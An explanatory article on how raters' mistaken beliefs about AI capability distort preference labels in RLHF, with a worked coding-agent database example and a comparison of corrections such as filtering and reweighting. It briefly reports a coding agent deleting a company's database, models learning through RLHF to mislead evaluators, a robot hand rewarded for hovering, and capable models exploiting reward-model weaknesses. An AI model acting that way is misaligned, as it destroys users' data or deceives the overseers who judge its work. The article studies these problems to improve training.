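# Correcting for raters' false beliefs about AI in preference-based training

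## How a belief about AI enters a preference label

In preference-based training, developers train an AI model on people's choices between alternative outputs. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same question, or watches two ways of carrying out the same task, and picks the one they prefer. The record of that choice is called a preference label. Developers collect many labels and adjust the model to produce more of what raters picked. The most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

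Preference-based training suits qualities that, unlike the correctness of a sum, nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is considerate. People can often tell which of two attempts is better, even if they couldn't have written either.

People's choices depend on what they want and what they believe. A patient who chooses surgery over tablets may want a quick recovery, or may wrongly believe that the tablets do not work. Similarly, a rater's choice between an AI system's outputs depends partly on what the rater believes the system can reliably do, which is called a capability belief. Raters can trust the system too much or too little, and either error can change which output they pick. Developers then have to decide how to handle a label based on a false belief.

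### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single score. In the last step, the language model generates outputs for more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT largely followed, and 31,000 for the last step. Leading developers now run many more stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. They still use preference labels for tasks where no such check exists.

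Raters often answer on a graded scale. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one output. Before fitting the reward model, developers usually discard the grades and record only which output was "chosen" and which was "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that output to the alternative, and both outputs may be wrong.

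To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each output has some value *r*, and that the chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference in value:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. If the two outputs have equal value, the rater picks each with probability 0.5. A gap of 1 in value raises the probability of picking the better output to 0.73, and a gap of 3.5 raises it to 0.97. Many versions multiply the gap by a scale factor that expresses how closely choices follow value. The rater almost always picks the better output when this factor is large and chooses almost at random when it is near zero. Adding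 100 to both values changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the gap between them.

To fit the reward model, the developer uses this formula in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and finding the scores that make those choices most probable. This amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. If 97 raters in 100 choose A, the fitted gap between the two scores is about 3.5. The gap depends on how often raters choose an output, and their reasons for choosing it don't enter the calculation.

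The reinforcement learning step then trains the model to raise its expected score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty limits how much the model changes, but it does not correct scores that favor the wrong responses.

### When the rater sees only part of the story

In the simplest use of RLHF, the rater sees a whole answer to a single prompt. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands or editing files. Its work is harder to judge because the rater may see only part of it and have to guess the rest. Four terms from reinforcement learning help describe that guess.

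A *policy* is the rule a model or agent uses to choose actions. Formally, it gives each possible action a probability in each state. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the reply. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions as an agent works, and raters often compare short segments of trajectories, or partial trajectories. The *value function*, V(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows a given policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* write it as A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s.

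Value and advantage both depend on the policy, because an action's worth depends on what the agent does next. For example, overtaking a lorry is a good move only for a driver who can get back into lane.

The standard preference formula for trajectories applies the logistic function to the rewards within each segment and ignores whatever comes after. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a case where this goes wrong. In a task where every step has a reward of −1, any two segments of two steps both total −2, so the formula predicts an even split, even if one contains better decisions and people would probably favour it. An alternative formula replaces the rewards with the optimal advantage. This credits the better decisions but assumes that raters judge each action as if the agent will behave perfectly from then on.

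*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people add an estimate of future reward to the reward they can see, so their choices reflect their beliefs as well as their goals. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give a formula in which the choice depends explicitly on the rater's beliefs about the agent. It uses the advantage under whatever policy the rater imagines the trained agent will follow.

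### Three beliefs that can be false

A rater can misjudge the output they are shown. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only hovering in front of it, so their positive feedback rewarded hovering. Lang and Forré describe a rater as scoring an observation by the features the rater believes it contains, each weighted by how much the rater likes it. The evaluators wanted the right behaviour but were wrong about whether they had seen it. Raters can make the same error with text and code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators misjudged 31.3% of programs before RLHF and 45.7% after it.

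A rater can also judge an output correctly but be wrong about what the trained system will later do in similar cases. The label helps train a policy that will face databases, roads and questions the rater has never seen. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can reach its destination directly along a cliff edge or by a longer road well away from the drop. A rater who sees a perfect drive along the cliff may prefer it, and would be right to if the trained car could repeat it. But if the car trained on that preference steers slightly less well, it will go over the edge. The rater could not discover this by watching the video more closely, because the drive it shows contains no mistake.

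People form such expectations by extrapolation. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for a person's belief that a model will answer question x correctly, after seeing how it answered another question x′. Someone who watches a model add two numbers correctly will expect it to get a similarly worded sum right. This inference is reasonable for human colleagues, whose skills tend to go together in familiar ways, but it can mislead when a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

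A rater's belief about how reliable AI is in general may never bear on the comparison directly, but it affects how hard the rater checks. Someone who expects an AI to be right has little reason to open the file, run the code or look up the figure. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed figures for greenhouse gas emissions, each presented as an AI's reading of a table in a company report. Among those whom the researchers had surveyed about their attitudes to AI a week before, people more favourable to AI missed more errors than sceptics did, but also rejected fewer correct figures. This result is consistent with trust in AI reducing checking, but does not prove it, because the survey measured broader attitudes rather than beliefs about reliability, and the researchers did not assign those attitudes.

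A rater's beliefs about the output shown and about how often the agent succeeds influence each other, but they need different remedies. A rater can correct a mistake about the output if given more time or a tool that runs the code. But the rater could verify every line and still not know how often the agent will succeed on the next hundred tasks. Someone has to measure the agent's record and tell the rater.

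### A coding agent and a database

Suppose a company has asked a coding agent to change the structure of a live database. The agent can make the change at once or first ask the user to confirm. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports a real case in which a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. A rater sees two short segments, one in which the agent begins the change and one in which it writes a question to the user. Both segments end before the outcome is known.

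Let a successful change be worth 10 to the rater and a failed one −20. Asking is worth 5, because it leads to a safe result but costs time and attention. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the value of acting at once is

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

This exceeds 5 only when p is greater than 25/30, or about 0.83. Below that, a person with these values should want the agent to ask.

A rater who believes that the agent succeeds 95% of the time values acting at 30 × 0.95 − 20 = 8.5, which is 3.5 more than asking. Under the logistic formula with a scale of 1, this rater chooses acting with probability σ(3.5), or 0.97. Using advantages gives the same probability. If the agent normally asks, the starting state has a value of 5, so the advantage of acting is 3.5 and the advantage of asking is 0. A formula that counted only the rewards inside the two segments would predict an even split, since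 neither segment contains a success or a failure.

Suppose the true rate is 60%. Acting is then worth −2, which is 7 less than asking. A rater who knew the rate would have chosen asking about 999 times in 1,000. That choice is the rater's *informed preference*, which is what a person would prefer if true beliefs replaced the relevant false ones. The rater's values, including how much they fear a broken database, are the same in both cases.

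A rater can also underestimate the agent. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time, but the rater believes it succeeds 60% of the time, perhaps from experience with an older system. The rater then values acting at −2 and almost always chooses to ask. Acting is actually worth 8.5, and an informed rater would choose it with probability 0.97.

| | Over-trusting rater | Over-sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|
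| Believed chance of success | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| True chance of success | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Value of acting, as the rater sees it | 8.5 | −2 |
| True value of acting | −2 | 8.5 |
| Value of asking | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that the rater chooses acting | 0.97 | 0.001 |
| Informed choice | Ask | Act |
| Average loss per task from following the label | 7 | 3.5 |

If every rater shares the over-trusting belief, the reward model scores acting about 3.5 above asking, and training produces an agent that changes databases without asking. Each such change leaves the user worse off by 7 on average. The opposite error produces an agent that interrupts people over work it could safely finish, and each interruption leaves the user worse off by 3.5. Over-trust is twice as harmful here because of the values in this example, where failure is much worse than delay. Dandekar and colleagues analyze the same two errors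 in an abstract task with one safe and one risky action, and also find that each can leave the trained agent with a lower return than it could have had.

A false belief can change how often raters choose an option even when it doesn't change which option looks better to them. If the true rate is 0.85 and raters believe it is 0.95, acting is better than asking at either rate. But at 0.85 acting is better by only 0.5, so informed raters would choose it about 62% of the time, and the reward model would learn a slight preference for it. Over-trusting raters choose it 97% of the time, and the reward model learns a strong preference.

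### What the label leaves out

The dataset entry is "act: chosen; ask: rejected". It doesn't include the rate the rater believed (0.95) or the true rate (0.60). A second rater might know that the true rate is 60% but hate interruptions enough to value being asked at −5.5. Acting is worth −2 to this rater, which is again 3.5 more than asking, so they also choose acting with probability 0.97. The labels don't distinguish the two raters, although a developer who wanted to serve both would have the agent ask the first and act without asking for the second.

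The labels cannot separate raters' beliefs from their values because the choices reveal at most one number, the gap in value between the options. That gap depends on four unknowns: the believed chance of success and the values of success, failure and asking. Collecting more labels of the same comparison measures the gap more precisely but doesn't determine the four unknowns. Random slips, such as a misplaced click, tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but a false belief that most raters share does not. If raters share such a belief, the reward model fits the wrong score more closely as the dataset grows.

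The label also doesn't show how sure the rater was. A rater who has no idea whether the agent would succeed, but must choose, leaves the same kind of entry as one who is sure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this among the common failures of preference data, since an answer given only because one was required may not reflect a preference at all. Graded scales help a little because they record how strongly the rater leans, but a strong lean can come from strong wishes or from a confident mistake.

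Economists have long discussed the gap between what people choose and what they prefer. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces it to Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a person's choices don't fully reveal their preferences. Lambert adds that a reward model compresses into one score everything that influenced the rater, including the rater's psychology, the interface and the framing of the question. The rater's beliefs about what AI can do also affect that score.

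A developer who suspects that some labels rest on false beliefs about AI has four main ways to respond:

- Use the labels as given, and train on the choices that raters actually made.
- Drop or reweight them, either by leaving out the labels of misinformed raters (filtering) or by letting those labels count for less when fitting the reward model (reweighting).
- Infer what the rater wants from a model of what the rater believes, which in the database example means reading the choice to act as the choice of someone who expected 95% success, and then working out what that person would want at 60%.
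- Inform raters before they choose, for instance by telling them how often the agent has succeeded at such changes.

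## The case for using the labels as given

The simplest response to a label that may rest on a false belief is to train on it anyway. A developer who does this doesn't need to test what raters believe or work out how their beliefs affected their choices. Many developers appear to do this by default, because nothing in their data would let them do anything else.

### What developers tell raters

Developers differ in how much they leave to the rater's judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares two cases from 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that in training InstructGPT they were "aligning to our preferences". They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers asked for judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness but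 "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They did not screen raters for agreement, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more closely checked dataset.

Coyne concludes that developers have different ideas of what raters are for. OpenAI's raters applied the researchers' judgement to cases the researchers had no time to settle, while Anthropic's supplied independent evidence. Raters might also have authority, as a representative group whose decision counts because of who they are, as a jury's does. A developer that sees raters as applying its own judgement can overrule any label it disagrees with, and one that sees them as a source of evidence has reason to discount mistaken labels. Using labels as given makes most sense if raters have authority, or if their pooled evidence is better than anything the developer could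 replace it with.

Recent practice is less well documented. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Developers often buy labels from specialist companies and rarely publish the long, detailed instructions they agree with them. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It includes the guidelines for a dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. The raters scored each answer on qualities such as correctness and clarity, chose between the two answers on a six-step scale, and explained the choice in a sentence or two. They could check claims with a search engine but could not use another AI model.

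The guidelines mention AI's abilities in two places. Raters had to skip any task "beyond model capability", such as opening a web page, reading a file on the computer or analysing an image. An answer earned full marks for correctness if it completed the task "within the limits of the assistant's capabilities and intended usage", and raters had to decide where those limits lay. The guidelines include no information on how often the models succeed at tasks within those limits, and no question about how often raters think they do.

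*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset built with instructions that left far more to the rater. The researchers told 3,603 people in five countries to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company might value. They also told raters not to let news articles or other outside sources influence them, whereas Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to look things up. The researchers recorded age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation, but their tables don't report raters' beliefs about AI.

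Neither team reports measuring raters' beliefs about AI capabilities, though companies that keep their methods private may measure them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the available datasets typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice. The omission matters because Dandekar and colleagues found in a study that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affect their preferences.

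### Averaging over many raters

One reason to leave the labels alone is that individual mistakes may cancel out. The classic version of this argument is Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters judge independently. If 101 raters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each is right less than half the time, so 101 raters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 2% of the time.

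In the database example, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and a person with the values given there should want it to ask unless it succeeds more than 83% of the time. Suppose half the raters believe the rate is 45% and half believe it is 75%. Everyone is wrong, but both beliefs are below 83%, as is the true rate. Nearly all the labels therefore favour asking, so averaging them produces an agent that asks, which is the right behaviour.

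Averaging across raters works only partly, because the reward model pools their choices rather than their beliefs. If half the raters believe 25% and half believe 95%, the average belief is still 60%. But one half almost always chooses asking and the other almost always chooses acting, so the reward model scores asking and acting about equally. The table applies the logistic formula to several groups of raters who all have the same values.

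| What raters believe (the true rate is 60%) | Average belief | Labels that favour acting | Score for acting minus score for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All believe 60% | 60% | 0.1% | −7.0 |
| Half believe 45%, half 75% | 60% | 4% | −3.2 |
| Half believe 25%, half 95% | 60% | 49% | −0.1 |
| One-fifth believe 60%, four-fifths 95% | 88% | 78% | +1.2 |
| All believe 95% | 95% | 97% | +3.5 |

When raters mostly err by trusting the AI too much, a small minority of well-informed raters cannot outweigh them. Asking would score as high as acting only if nearly half the raters knew the true rate.

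Ordinary quality checks can strengthen a bias that most raters share. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for each comparison and kept the three that agreed most. This is a sensible way to remove careless work, but if four raters over-trust the agent and a fifth knows its true record, it discards the fifth rater's label. The remaining labels agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement), but raters who share a false belief also agree with one another.

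Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that pooling labels works when raters disagree mainly through random error. But in two existing datasets, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors had cancelled out, the average would have barely changed. The datasets show that raters' errors can lean in one direction, but they cover values and harm, so they don't show that raters' beliefs about AI do too.

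Defenders of uncorrected labels can reply that a developer has to know which way raters are biased before correcting for it. A developer who assumes that raters trust AI too much, when they are actually too sceptical, will make the labels worse. When the direction of the bias is unknown, it is safer to recruit raters with varied experience of AI, since they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

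### Users who share the raters' beliefs

Even if raters' errors don't cancel, users may make the same errors. Someone who thinks a coding agent succeeds 95% of the time will find its questions tiresome. If a developer wants to know which agent customers will choose and rate highly, a rater who shares the customers' mistaken beliefs may predict that better than an informed one.

The prediction depends on how closely raters resemble users. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes an attempt to recruit people who matched each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity. This was difficult because many people over 55 needed live help with the labelling software, and the requirement to know some English may have kept out people with less education. The researchers later selected subsets that roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity,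 but not for education. Even a perfect demographic match wouldn't guarantee a match in beliefs about AI. Wang and colleagues wanted specialists and required software engineering experience for coding tasks. An engineer may trust a coding agent much more, or much less, than the shop owner whose database it changes.

A more serious difficulty is that users see the results of the agent's changes, so a label that predicts their first reaction well can predict their later reaction badly. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, more than nine in ten users will see a failure within their first five changes. Suppose a user believes the success rate is 95%, as firmly as if they had seen 19 of 20 changes succeed. Ten more changes, with six successes and four failures, bring the total to 25 successes in 30, or 83%, the rate at which asking is as good as acting. By then the user has gained 60 from the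 successes and lost 80 from the failures, while an agent that asked every time would have delivered 50.

Some failures are never discovered, and the user may then stay satisfied. Several people can read a report, for example, without noticing that a figure in it is wrong. But in such cases the developer can no longer judge from the user's satisfaction whether the agent has served the user well.

A stronger reply is that training the agent on corrected labels leaves users' false beliefs in place. In the example, asking leads to a safe result only if the user checks something before saying yes. A user who is sure the change will work may approve it without looking. The change then fails just as often, and the user has also lost time answering the question. An agent trained on informed preferences may therefore do little for uninformed users. This is a good reason not to rely on corrected labels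 alone, and also a reason to tell users the agent's true success rate.

### Who decides which beliefs are false

To correct a label, a developer has to say what the rater got wrong. In the database example, that means supplying the 60% figure, and the company that built and sells the agent usually holds the test records. Correcting over-sceptical raters gives the company an agent that does more on its own and may look more capable to customers. If it also corrects over-trusting raters, the agent will interrupt people more often and draw attention to its own failures. The company could therefore correct only the sceptical raters and describe the agent's greater independence as a gain in accuracy.

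This worry about incentives does not depend on the philosophical defence of actual preferences, including Robert Sugden's critique of "purified" ones, because it would apply even if everyone agreed that informed preferences were the right target. Coyne describes a related danger, "responsibility laundering", in which a developer claims to defer to raters while keeping most of the control. If an agent trained on corrected labels deleted a customer's data, the developer could attribute this to human feedback, even though no human had given those labels.

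Leaving the labels alone doesn't remove the developer's influence, though. Wang and colleagues decided which tasks were beyond the models' capability, who could be a rater and which labels to drop. A success rate is also a fact that an outsider with access to the agent can check. Coyne recommends relying on raters' evidence for factual questions unless the designers have special expertise, and a developer with thousands of test runs has that expertise about how often its own agent fails.

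But even if the company reports only true figures, it can change which labels count as mistakes by choosing which databases to test. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of small practice databases and 60% of large live ones. Raters who want the agent to ask look like misinformed sceptics if the company uses the 95% figure, but they are right if it uses the 60% figure.

The developer's conflict of interest is a strong argument against letting it correct labels privately, using its own measurements. The argument is weaker if the developer publishes its correction rules in advance, applies them equally to excessive trust and excessive scepticism, and uses success rates measured by an outside body. Until such rules and measurements are in place, leaving the labels alone gives a developer one fewer chance to favour its own product.

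### How much still depends on human labels

Developers need raters for less than they once did, and the question would matter less if they stopped needing them altogether. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, and a rubric is a written list of what a good answer should contain.

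In the database example, automatic checks can make the rater's belief about the agent irrelevant. A developer could run the agent on thousands of database copies and reward success, failure and asking at the same values as before. An agent that fails 40% of the time would get more reward by asking, so training would favour asking. People would still have to judge how bad a failure is, but they would not have to guess how often it happens.

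*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar method for factual questions, in which NVIDIA rewarded a model for declining to answer when unsure and adjusted that reward to balance accuracy against invented answers. Training on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded results can also make an agent more careful before it acts. In the experiments with Nemotron 3.5 Super, before training on tool-use tasks, the agent often acted without finding the data or rule that a task depended on. After the training, the share of tasks in which it never opened the inbox or Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%.

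Other developers replace raters with AI models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training method that uses an existing open reward model to score outputs, with no new human labels. Some developers instead have an AI model judge outputs against written principles. Coyne points out that the designers' preferences enter through the principles, while the AI judge applies those principles using what it learned from human writing. That writing includes people's opinions of AI, so the judge may repeat some of the raters' mistakes.

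Human preferences still shape the parts of a model's behaviour that are hardest to check. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, followed by a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the quality of interaction. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained a "teacher" model mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. The final model learned from this teacher on 20% of prompts in one round of training and 30% in the next. It is less clear how much other developers rely on people, and Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

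Old labels also remain in use. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both draw on the HelpSteer3 labels and on votes from Arena, a public site where people compare models. The HelpSteer3 raters were judging models that were popular in August 2024, and their guidelines treated web access and image analysis as things those models couldn't do. Nemotron 3.5 Super can do both. So a rater's belief about AI may have been accurate in 2024 but false of the model now being trained on the label.

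Developers still need people to judge things such as whether a story is engaging and whether a report meets a profession's unwritten standards. They also need people to judge when a model should interrupt a user, wherever they can't build a realistic test or the damage takes months to appear. Raters' errors in these areas may also do more harm as models improve. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model during RLHF. If over-trusting raters have taught a reward model to favour confident action, a more capable agent may find more ways to earn that reward, even if those raters' labels make up only a small part of its training.

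## The case for dropping or reweighting misinformed raters

Training on every label lets misinformed raters outvote informed ones when they are the majority. A developer can instead identify the misinformed raters and downweight or drop their labels. This requires a way to tell who holds false beliefs, but not a theory of how those beliefs affect choices. Every remaining label is also a choice that a person actually made, which is not true if the developer rewrites labels.

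### Testing what raters know about an agent

The most direct way to find misinformed raters is a calibration test. The developer shows each rater some tasks that the agent has already attempted, hides the results, and asks how likely the agent was to succeed at each one. In the database example, the tasks might be twenty changes to live databases.

Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade such answers. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

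Brier score = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the rater's forecast for task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If the agent succeeds at a rate t and the rater always answers q, the expected score is

(q − t)² + t(1 − t)

The first term is the penalty for being wrong about the rate. The second is error that even a well-informed rater can't avoid, since knowing the rate doesn't reveal which attempts failed. When the true rate is 60%, a rater who knows it will score 0.24 on average, and one who believes it is 95% will score about 0.36. Raters minimise their expected score by stating the rate they believe, so a developer can pay them for low scores without giving them a reason to misreport their beliefs.

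Short tests are unreliable. On ten tasks, the over-trusting rater scores better than the informed one if the agent fails no more than twice, which happens about 17% of the time. On twenty tasks, the over-trusting rater scores better about 5% of the time. A developer with thousands of test runs can remove most of the luck by comparing forecasts with the agent's measured failure rate instead of with individual outcomes.

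The score penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A rater who answers 25% is as far from the truth as one who answers 95%, so both have an expected score of 0.36. A single cut-off therefore removes raters who are too sceptical as readily as those who are too trusting, which makes it harder for a company to correct only the errors that hurt its product. The company could still bias the result by testing raters on unusually easy databases.

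### Turning test scores into weights

Once raters have scores, the developer can drop everyone above a cut-off or give each label a weight. The weighted version of the reward model's loss is

L = −(1/W) Σ wᵢ log σ(r(chosenᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ))

where wᵢ is the weight of label i and W is the sum of the weights. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary loss. A label with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the sum, so filtering is the special case in which every weight is either 0 or 1. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to this same loss, on the grounds that preference data is noisy and comes from many kinds of source.

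Reducing the weight on misinformed raters' labels changes which option scores higher only if the weight is quite small. In the earlier case, where one rater in five knows the true rate of 60% and the rest believe 95%, the reward model scores acting 1.2 above asking if all labels count equally. The developer has to cut the over-trusting raters' weight to about 0.27 to bring the two options level. At a weight of 0.1, acting scores about 1 below asking. It scores 7 below, as it would if everyone knew the rate, only when the weight is zero.

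A rater's weight can also vary between comparisons. A rater who over-trusts the database agent may be an excellent judge of politeness, and dropping all of that rater's labels would waste good data. The developer can keep the useful labels and set the weight to zero just for comparisons where the agent's success rate is relevant to the choice.

Most existing methods estimate reliability without a calibration test. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes one that estimates each rater's reliability from the votes, then gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. It excludes ties when measuring agreement, because a tie usually means the rater is uncertain or indifferent. The method applies these weights in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference labels without a separate reward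 model.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead compares labels with the model's own predictions. It adjusts only the labels that conflict with those predictions and leaves the rest at a weight of exactly 1. In tests with 10–30% of labels deliberately flipped, its corrections fell mostly on the flipped labels, and the resulting model did better than one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels.

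Both methods work well when mistakes are scattered among mostly sound labels. When most raters share a false belief, either method can discount the informed minority. The HelpSteer3 rule of keeping the three labels that agree most can do the same. A calibration test avoids this problem because it compares raters with the agent's results rather than with one another.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

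The fullest evidence on the effects of dropping raters concerns inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which the same person had rated identical or similar material more than once, which is rare in preference data. In PRISM, people scored AI replies by how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts by how harmful an accurate and helpful reply would be. Both used scales of about 100 points.

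The researchers first counted two ratings as inconsistent if one person scored similar items at least 15 points apart. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of the similar pairs they rated, and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, then gave 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

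To find out why, the researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given conflicting scores to an identical prompt and reply. They judged that in 25 the rater had no real preference to report, as with the greetings. In 14 the rater seemed to have made up a preference on the spot, stressing different considerations each time. Four looked like confusion or inattention, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These are the researchers' interpretations, because nobody asked the raters to explain their scores.

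For harm ratings, they used another measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random samples of the same person's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates related prompts similarly, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to their scores.

The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. Across individuals, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, which is still a sizeable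 change.

The researchers then simulated a small labelling project by drawing five raters at a time and taking their majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their more detailed account, 17 prompts changed verdict when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. With only five raters, the verdict can flip by chance when raters are closely divided, so some of these changes may have little to do with consistency.

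None of this shows that the stricter verdicts were better. Raters can consistently apply the wrong standard, and dropping the less consistent raters makes a dataset less permissive as well as less noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering or weighting improves the reward model, which is what a developer would most want to know.

They also found no easy way to screen people in advance. Race, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in people's inconsistency. In their model of the PluriHarms data, differences between themes accounted for about half of the unexplained variation, and lasting differences between people for only about a ninth. If knowledge of AI also varies this much by topic, one test score per rater will not be enough, because someone may know how often an agent damages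 a database but not how often it misreads a contract.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that checking raters for consistency by repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add only $250. But they acknowledge that a rater who consistently applies an odd interpretation of the instructions will pass this check. A rater who consistently holds a false belief about an AI agent will pass for the same reason.

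A consistency check can even favour misinformed raters. In the earlier case where the database agent succeeds 85% of the time, informed raters choose acting 62% of the time, while raters who believe the success rate is 95% choose it 97% of the time. If raters answer the same question twice, an informed rater's answers will match only 53% of the time and an over-trusting rater's 94% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a rater whose answers match about half the time probably has no real preference. Here the check would apply that label to the informed rater, whose answers vary because the choice is close.

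### When false beliefs and values go together

A calibration test would identify the over-trusting rater, but dropping that rater can create another problem. Suppose 100 raters compare acting at once with asking first. As before, a successful change is worth 10 to all of them, a failed one is worth −20, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. Sixty raters believe it succeeds 95% of the time and value asking at −3 because they dislike being asked. The other forty know the true rate and value asking at 5.

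The sixty think acting is worth 8.5, which is 11.5 more than asking, so they almost always choose acting. The forty know that acting is worth −2, which is 7 less than asking is worth to them, so they almost always choose asking. Trained on everyone's labels, the reward model slightly favours acting. After a calibration test correctly identifies the sixty and the developer drops them, the reward model strongly favours asking.

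If someone had told the sixty raters the true rate, acting would have been worth −2 to them and asking −3, so they would still have chosen acting 73% of the time. They were wrong about the agent, but they also hate interruptions, and filtering removed that dislike from the data along with the error.

| Labels used for training | Share favouring acting | Score for acting minus score for asking |
|---|---|---|
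| All 100 raters, as given | 60% | +0.4 |
| Only the forty informed raters | 0.1% | −7.0 |
| All 100 raters, if everyone knew the true rate | 44% | −0.2 |

If every rater were informed, the labels would be almost evenly split. In the filtered data, raters appear to agree, so a developer who sees only that data has no reason to offer a setting that lets some users turn the questions off.

Filtering may still do less harm than leaving the labels alone. An agent that always acts leaves each of the forty worse off by 7 per task than if it asked, or 280 in total. An agent that always asks leaves each of the sixty worse off by only 1 than if it acted, or 60 in total. If it makes sense to add up gains and losses across people, filtering is clearly better here. But if the sixty hated questions more, so that asking was worth −8 to them, an agent that always asks would leave them worse off by 360 in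 total, and filtering would do more harm.

Trust and impatience could plausibly be linked, since people who hand their work to an agent because they are short of time may come to trust it without checking and may also resent its questions. The PluriHarms results show a similar link, in that the raters whom a consistency filter would remove were also more permissive about harm.

Before dropping the raters who failed the calibration test, a developer can check whether their preferences differ from those of the raters who passed. It could ask all the raters how much they would mind a two-minute interruption, or have them compare outputs where the agent's reliability makes no difference. Dropping the raters who failed is fairly safe if the two groups answer much alike, but if they answer differently, it would remove a point of view from the data.

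### Letting informed raters stand in for others

When groups are missing from their data, survey researchers often give more weight to the people who most resemble those missing. Inverse-probability weighting does this by giving each informed person a weight of 1 divided by the probability that someone with their characteristics is informed.

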